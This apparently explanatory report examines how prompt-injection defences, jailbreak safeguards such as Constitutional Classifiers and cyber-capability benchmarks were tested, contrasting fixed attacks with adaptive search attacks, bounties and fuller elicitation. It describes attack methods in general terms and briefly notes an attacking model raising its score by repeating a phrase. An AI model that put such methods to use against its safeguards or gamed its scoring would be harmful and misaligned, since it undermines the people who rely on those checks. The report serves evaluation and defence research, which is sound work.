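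These per-submission rates are a poor way to compare defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This difference may come from the participants rather than from Spotlighting, since they ranged from experts to people who kept submitting much the same thing, and they put more effort into some challenges than others. But the contest shows that people can find weaknesses that an automated search misses.

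### Why the original tests missed the weaknesses

Testing a defence against a fixed list measures its resistance to attacks that someone has already written. Developers often use similar attacks to design or train the defence, which can then learn the wording of those attacks without learning to resist the same request in other words. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing defences check whether a text resembles a known injection, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. An attacker can reword an injection so that it no longer resembles a known one but still has the same goal.

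He and colleagues re-tested seven of the twelve defences on two small models and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, selected because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

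An automatic search can fail for technical reasons even when a working attack exists. GCG, a widely used gradient-based method, normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. If a tester stops early or uses settings chosen for a different model, the search may fail because of those choices rather than because the defence works. The search also needs a measure of progress. If the only feedback is "succeeded" or "failed", and every early attempt fails, the search amounts to random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

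A flawed scoring method can also misdirect the search for attacks. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had exploited the scoring in this way.

The tests of MELON help separate the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search with no information about MELON reached 76%, and one with full details of how it worked reached 95%. Most of the increase therefore came from trying again with feedback. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* tested the value of inside knowledge by having AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel, and design attacks around it. This raised success rates by as much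 as 50–60%.

### Whether an attacker's effort should count

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They test whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Choosing the most promising attack for each defence is reasonable for this purpose, since a real attacker would do the same. But as the researchers acknowledge, the success rates therefore can't be used to rank the defences.

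One objection is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. An email assistant that resists all but the most persistent attackers is safer than one that follows instructions from anyone who emails it. Jebreel and colleagues made a similar argument about privacy attacks, treating those that require a lot of resources as less of a threat.

Nasr and colleagues reply that computational difficulty can provide security only when breaking the defence is beyond current technology, as in cryptography. A defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't meet that standard. Athalye and colleagues took the same position in 2018, writing that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equally robust one that takes one second. But Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice because they block some unsophisticated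 attacks.

Their own figures show how much effort these defences demand. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 attempts without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. These medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the cost of attacking the stronger defences. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a measure that includes failures:

cost per success = average effort per target / attack success rate

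It then divides the effort needed for a successful attack on the defended model by the effort needed on the undefended one. A rough estimate from Nasr and colleagues' results, treating each median as an average and counting 800 attempts for every failed search, is 13 attempts per success on undefended Gemini, about 22 with Spotlighting and about 370 with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore makes a success take nearly 30 times as many attempts, although it lowers the success rate only from 100% to 71%. Most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts, and if an attacker always gave up at 200, that factor would fall to about 10.

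The objection therefore partly holds for PIGuard but barely holds for Spotlighting, at least on Gemini. Needing even 370 automated attempts would not stop a determined attacker, though it might deter someone who sends a single message to thousands of strangers. The attacker also needs feedback. In the tests of filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score for each text, which an outsider attacking a company's agent usually could not see. This matters less when the filter is public, as Protect AI and PromptGuard are, because the attacker can practise on a private copy.

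Several other papers from 2026 also measure success against effort. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that success rates depend strongly on the attack's budget, and that many comparisons let each method keep its original settings. It proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that the usual rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget, so its own measure gives less credit for successes that take more steps.

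Counting attempts on one target can overstate the protection if the attacker can reuse a successful attack. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set fraction of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimate includes the cost of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable, which is much harder than getting it to work once.

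### How the defences' developers responded

Some developers had been cautious from the start. *SecAlign* (2024), which describes the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, says "We do not regard SecAlign as a standalone solution to prompt injection attacks". MELON's developers, by contrast, called it a "provable defense" in their paper's title. Nasr and colleagues criticise how developers tested their defences, but don't name any company that treated one of the twelve as a guarantee.

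All five developers of Data Sentinel had co-written *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025), published five months before the re-test. It argued that existing defences were less successful than reported and called for testing them with adaptive attacks. Meta-SecAlign's developers accepted the re-test's result in a 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which cites it and says that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

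Meta, which makes PromptGuard, called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), three weeks after the re-test appeared. It still offers PromptGuard as one layer of protection, but advises developers to limit what agents can do. An agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An email agent that reads strangers' messages and has access to the whole inbox would need a person's approval to write to anyone new. The software developer Simon Willison recommended this rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon.

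### A defence that did better in the same test

Developers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign have since built a stronger defence, described in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It addresses two faults the paper identifies in Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign was trained only on simple, fixed attacks, whereas SecPO trains on the best of 240 attempted attacks for each example. Meta-SecAlign's training also kept the model close to how the undefended model responds to text containing the injection, which made it more likely to obey the attacker. SecPO instead keeps the model close to how the undefended model responds when the injection is absent.

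They then repeated Nasr and colleagues' search attack on the same 80 scenarios, with up to 800 attempts each. All three rows are for versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model.

| Version | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign cut the fixed attack's success rate by a factor of twelve, but the search attack succeeded in only two fewer of the 80 scenarios than it did with no defence. Against SecPO, the search succeeded in seven of 80 scenarios (8.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 17%). This is much better evidence of SecPO's safety than a failed fixed attack, because the same search succeeded against the two positive controls, the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign.

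SecPO's developers ran the test themselves. The thirteen image defences broken in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests run by their developers. One of SecPO's developers, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the search attack for the 2025 study. The search adapts to the responses it gets, but Nasr and colleagues designed it before SecPO existed. SecPO was also trained on attacks from another search in which a language model revises its earlier attempts. In two further tests, a different kind of search and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. The repeated test used the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defended models resist fewer attacks as the attacking model gets stronger.

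### Defences that restrict the agent

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such an agent is certain to fail, because nothing the agent reads later can add an action. But the agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as following instructions in a document the user has asked it to act on. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing these defences on tasks of that kind. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* set out a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions, and said that nobody yet knew whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

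*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a simpler defence outside the model. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups, and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. The rule of three would put its leak rate below 0.02%, but that rule assumes the attacks are independent, and here the attacker built each round on the results of earlier ones.

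## Deployed jailbreak safeguards after thousands of hours of testing

Some developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, which tests them harder than a fixed list of old prompts does. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that 183 people had spent thousands of hours attacking a new safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak. Within about a week, members of the public found one in a different version of the safeguard.

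### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, count a jailbreak as universal if it gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject. They argue that an untrained person would need a universal jailbreak to make a chemical or biological weapon. Making such a weapon involves many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use.

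They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere, and someone with training might need help with only one or two. Simon Willison similarly objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of Anthropic's questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

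### The bounty on Anthropic's prototype

The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, adds two programs to the model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer by how much key information it had in common with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as those answers.

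None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report passed on five. Participants had little reason to aim for that standard, because answers needed only half that detail to qualify for payment. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, but more than 30 passed on the easiest, so the same attacks might have counted as universal if the questions had been easier.

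Sharma and colleagues traced one apparently universal jailbreak to a fault in the software around the classifiers, and did not count it. That is fair in a test of the classifiers alone, but the same fault in a released product would have let real attackers through.

The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that participants may have overstated the hours used to calibrate the estimate. Many of the attempts were also weak. In a sample of the participants' prompts, only about 16% drew harmful answers from a model with no safeguards. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions.

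The prototype was also too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak, so failed attacks on a very strict system are weak evidence that a usable one is safe.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons misuse, with smaller classifiers that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The evidence for its robustness came from automatically generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

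In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

| | Bounty on the prototype | Public challenge |
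|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

These differences rule out a direct comparison. Anthropic points out that the automatic grader made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

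The two results would be compatible even if the safeguards had been identical. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, and each hour has the same independent chance of success, a 4,720-hour campaign has a 28% chance of finding none (exp(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28).

### Why hours are not independent trials

Under the same assumption, the rule of three would put the prototype's rate below one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, but the assumption is wrong because attackers learn from their failures. In the public challenge, all four people who passed every question did so in the last two of seven days. If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of all four falling in those two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so people may have tried harder later in the week, but learning is probably part of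 the explanation.

The bounty's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours will never find it, but a single persistent expert will. Many participants may also have repeated each other's attempts with the same well-known methods.

The bounty therefore shows only that 183 people, with this access and these incentives, found no universal jailbreak for ten particular questions in about 4,720 hours. It doesn't establish how likely they were to find one in the next hour, or how likely a different group would be to fail.

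### The successor system

Anthropic later ran similar bounties on four newer set-ups. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers with at least half the unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight questions. A universal jailbreak has to do so on all eight.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
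|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

The production version decides which conversations need a closer look by checking the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of queries. Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break it, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

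The previous design can serve as a positive control because testers found four universal jailbreaks in it over 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would expect 1.1 in the 198,000 queries made against the production version, and would find none about 32% of the time. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the production version is more robust than the previous design. This calculation treats queries as independent and ignores changes to the bounty. For the production version, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would make the result somewhat stronger evidence of robustness.

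The two-stage version received a longer test. By the same calculation, a system as weak as the previous design would have had only a 4% chance of getting through 569,000 queries without a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty gave reasonable evidence that this version improved on the previous design, but it did not show what better-equipped attackers could do.

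A universal jailbreak doesn't always give an attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the previous design using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They still consider such attacks a concern because the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce accuracy less.

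### Government tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures robustness partly by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. It also varied by subject, from about five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute had broken every system it tested, so the improvement was visible only in the time required.

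In April 2026 the institute tested the safeguards OpenAI had built to stop people using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final set-up was effective because the version it received had a configuration problem.

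According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in each of several rounds of testing and repair, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI tried to block each reported jailbreak before the July launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

"Within hours" also depends on who is attacking and what they can see. The institute's testers could read the exact policy wording and the conversation-monitoring program's reasoning, and they immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider without this access would probably need longer. Experience also reduces the time. OpenAI says the private firms it hires carry their techniques and knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. A few hours of testing a new model may therefore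 build on months of earlier work, so even separate campaigns aren't fully independent.

### A clean result from fixed attacks

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject. None was universal on GPT-5.6 Sol or on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

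The test had good positive controls. Of the 500 expert-built jailbreaks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the clean results show that the other two models resist attacks that work well on other models. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and it says the result "does not guarantee security". GPT-5.5 also got through its tests without a universal jailbreak, although the institute had broken an earlier configuration of that model's safeguards in six hours.

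FAR.AI reports its null result as a cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it says it found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models "below an estimated $14,000". That is a lower limit for someone using FAR.AI's search method, not for every attacker. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 70 hours of an expert's time, much more than the few hours the institute often needed for GPT-5.6. The two results don't contradict each other, because the institute had more access and OpenAI had tried to block the specific jailbreaks the institute found before FAR.AI ran its test.

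The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, once Anthropic had addressed the problem, and FAR.AI's clean result came two weeks later.

### How developers word their results

Anthropic's post warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak" and recommended additional defences. But it also described the updated system as having "a similar level of robustness" to the prototype, although the evidence for the update came from automated tests rather than thousands of hours of human attacks. A short newsletter summary, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, went further, putting the prototype's success against human attackers beside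 the updated version's low refusal rate and compute overhead as if one system had achieved both.

The GPT-5.6 card reports the institute's testing carefully. It describes what access the institute had, and says that the institute succeeded in every round, roughly how long it took, and that it expects more jailbreaks. The card also says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, so OpenAI aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

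The GPT-5.5 card is less careful. Just after describing the institute's unverified fix, it says of separate tests by outside experts that "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked". A hurried reader could think this includes the institute's jailbreak. Even for the separate tests, the sentence shows only that OpenAI had blocked attacks it already knew about.

A 0% success rate in the GPT-5.6 card has the same limitation. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as without the jailbreak. It solved 10.0% with the initial safeguards on and 0% after further changes. The 0% result shows that the changes worked against that jailbreak, but only a new search against the updated system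 would show how hard it is to find another.

In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI reported elsewhere that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those tests, but refusal rates don't measure how many hours an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

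## Hacking benchmarks that models failed until given tools and more attempts

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has a skill at all, unlike tests of jailbreak safeguards, which measure how hard it is to reach a skill the model already has. If the model lacks the skill, the developer doesn't need safeguards to block it, so a low score can be a reason to release the model with fewer protections. In 2024, two teams repeated hacking tests on which language models had done badly and found that much of the failure came from how earlier testers had set up the tests. On one group of tasks, a model's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 out of 1 once it had tools and several attempts.

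### How the set-up limits the score

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's skill, including building the scaffold, wording the prompt, supplying tools, setting the number of steps and attempts, and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. A low score can result from a lack of skill or from a poor choice in any of these.

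Extra attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 88%. But if a task requires running a program and the model has no way to run one, its chance on each attempt may be close to 0. Extra attempts then add almost nothing, but giving the model tools can raise its chance on each attempt.

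Scoring a model by the best of its many attempts is reasonable for hacking because attackers can usually see whether an attempt worked. An attacker who fails 19 times and then succeeds has used only some extra time and computing power. The same scoring would overstate how useful a model is for medical advice, since a patient can't tell which of 20 answers is right.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

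In April 2024 Bhatt and colleagues at Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some of the tasks, the model receives the source code of a small flawed program and must supply an input that triggers the flaw. Every model had a low average score on these tasks, where 1.0 is a full pass, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

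Two members of Project Zero, a Google security team, quoted that conclusion in *Project Naptime* and argued that the tasks were unrealistically hard. As Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe the original set-up, the model had to reply with the input and nothing else, in a fixed format. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, all of which human experts do routinely. In June 2024 they published results from a different set-up:

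- The model could reason at length before acting.
- It had a tool for browsing the code, a debugger for watching the program run, and Python for calculations.
- A checker confirmed automatically whether an attempt had worked.
- The model could make up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each.

They also reran Meta's original prompt, with one attempt and with 20, which lets readers separate the effect of extra attempts from that of the new set-up. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, where a program writes more data than it has reserved space for.

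| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The well-known rise from 0.05 to 1.00 is for a single model, GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had reported as scoring 0.05. Most of the rise came from tools and room to reason, which increased the model's score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt. Without them, it reached only 0.20 in twenty attempts, and every success was partial. The benchmark gives half marks for an input of about the right length, and the GPT models' answers varied enough to hit that length by luck.

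None of this rise came from using newer models. The two Gemini models were not in Meta's paper, but with the original prompt they did no better than the older models. Extra attempts barely helped Gemini 1.5 Pro without tools, but with tools they raised its score from 0.40 to 0.99.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained very little from Naptime, which could mean that it lacked the skill. Glazunov and Brand suspected that the prompt was the cause, because it followed Meta's wording in not mentioning that the model had to exploit a flaw. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too, but reported no test of this.

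#### The less certain gain

On the other group of tasks, called advanced memory corruption, Glazunov and Brand reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. These scores come from different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored the 0.76, and it had scored 0.16 in Meta's tests. The 0.76 is also too high as a measure of skill, because some of the programs had a second, much easier fault that Meta had not intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

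On the corrected tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with the original prompt and one attempt. Memory faults do not always cause a crash that testers can reproduce, so Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that detects them. This change alone raised the score to 0.26, which means the original scoring had missed more than half of the apparent successes. Twenty attempts then raised the score to 0.32. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with one attempt and 0.55 with 20.

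If every task had a 32% chance of success per attempt, the model would have solved about 98% of them within ten attempts each using Naptime. It actually solved 51%, which means many tasks were beyond this model with these tools, however often it tried.

With the original prompt, the score was the same after 20 attempts as after ten. With Naptime, the model scored well above that plateau, which a tester might have taken for the limit of its ability. Naptime's own step limit also affected scores. On the uncorrected tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand allowed 32 steps per attempt instead of 16.

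They did not conclude that the models of 2024 were dangerous. These tasks always contain a flaw, and the way to reach it is always known, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look. Project Zero thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect that work much. Meta's practical conclusion may therefore have been right for 2024, even though the low scores were poor evidence for it. Glazunov and Brand thought the greater danger was that such a restrictive test could miss a real breakthrough later.

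### InterCode-CTF

In a "capture the flag" challenge, players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF, released in 2023, contains 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Its developers reported that GPT-4 solved 40. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 it attempted, or about 30%. In September EnIGMA, which used specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of the 100.

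In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) using only well-known methods. They write in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that DeepMind's low score had made it seem that models had little ability to carry out attacks.

The percentages slightly exaggerate the differences because Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade left out 15 challenges, most of which relied on websites that were no longer available. EnIGMA's 72 solved challenges would be at most 85% of the remaining ones, and Palisade's 81 would be 81% of the full set.

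The original agent had only ten turns, remembered only the last five, and saw only the first 500 characters of each result. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues gave the agent its full history, up to 30 turns, and a set of common security programs. They also had it write down its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through.

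| Set-up | Challenges solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original design, one attempt | 26 |
| GPT-4o, original design, ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, improved design, five attempts | 79 |
| The same, but with o1-preview making the plan | 81 |
| The same, but with the smaller GPT-4o mini taking the actions | 71 |

Nine more attempts raised the number of challenges solved by 17. The improved design raised it by another 36, with half as many attempts. Using o1-preview, a newer model, for the plan added only two more. The model made a larger difference in the original design, where o1-preview solved 49 challenges on its first attempt and GPT-4o solved 26. No single change accounts for the result, since undoing any one of the design improvements reduced the number solved by between two and eight.

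Some of the success may have come from memory. One of the agents sometimes guessed flags from other challenges, which suggests that the training data included parts of the benchmark. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that they may have been easy. If it had remembered all nine and could not have solved any of them otherwise, the 95% would fall to about 85%. Memory could have helped with other challenges too, but it can't easily explain why the same model went from 26 to 79.

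Turtayev and colleagues wrote that their results contradict earlier research suggesting that leading models "cannot do cybersecurity". They cite CyberSecEval 2 as an example, but in that paper Bhatt and colleagues concluded only that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence. Turtayev and colleagues showed that the original design badly underestimated GPT-4o, and that ten attempts raised GPT-4's score from 40 challenges to 53. They did not re-test Gemini 1.0, so it is unknown how much of DeepMind's low score came from the set-up and how much from a weaker model.

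Both benchmarks are now of historical interest. The models are more than two years old, and current ones can attack whole simulated networks.

### Simulated networks and token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once relied mostly on public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, so the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company in 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

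AISI plots steps completed against tokens used, up to 100 million per run, instead of reporting a single score. The curve shows whether a model has stopped making progress or has just run out of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used such curves to check whether the institute's limits were high enough. They measured how fast the average score *y* was still rising when the budget ran out:

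growth = (*y* at the full budget − *y* at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 61% at 50 million, its growth is 1/log₁₀(2), or 3.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues treated anything below 1 point as a plateau. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Mythos Preview at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one, probably because it lacked the skill.

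However, a model could count as "still improving" after a very small gain. Each model made five runs at each of the 71 tasks, or 355 in all, so two extra successes in the second half of the budget were enough to pass the 1-point mark. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of five runs was enough. The curves therefore show that some runs succeeded late, but not that a larger budget would produce much higher scores.

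Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million raised them by only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve describes only one way of running the test, and that different tools might produce further gains. Naptime, for example, overtook a flat score in 2024.

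Budget limits also affect forecasts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. The February estimate allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, a twentieth of the budget at which all ten models were still improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a fixed low limit may hide more ability with each generation.

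A low token limit may affect comparisons between models less than it affects their scores. AISI matched leading open-weight models with the closed models that performed most like them, using 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same when it repeated the test with 50 million tokens per attempt and a larger set of tasks.

#### The first full completion

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. At that rate, a tester would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail in a single run and a 34% chance of seeing it fail three times in a row. Results on this range vary a great deal between runs. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst.

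*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten runs. With so few runs, two equally capable models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least as much as these two versions did in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten runs.

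### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is weakly defended, and AISI had built a route through it. In December 2026 the institute published results from a range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title compromised the network in every completed run, and that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

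| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | not applicable | not applicable |

The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs would put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

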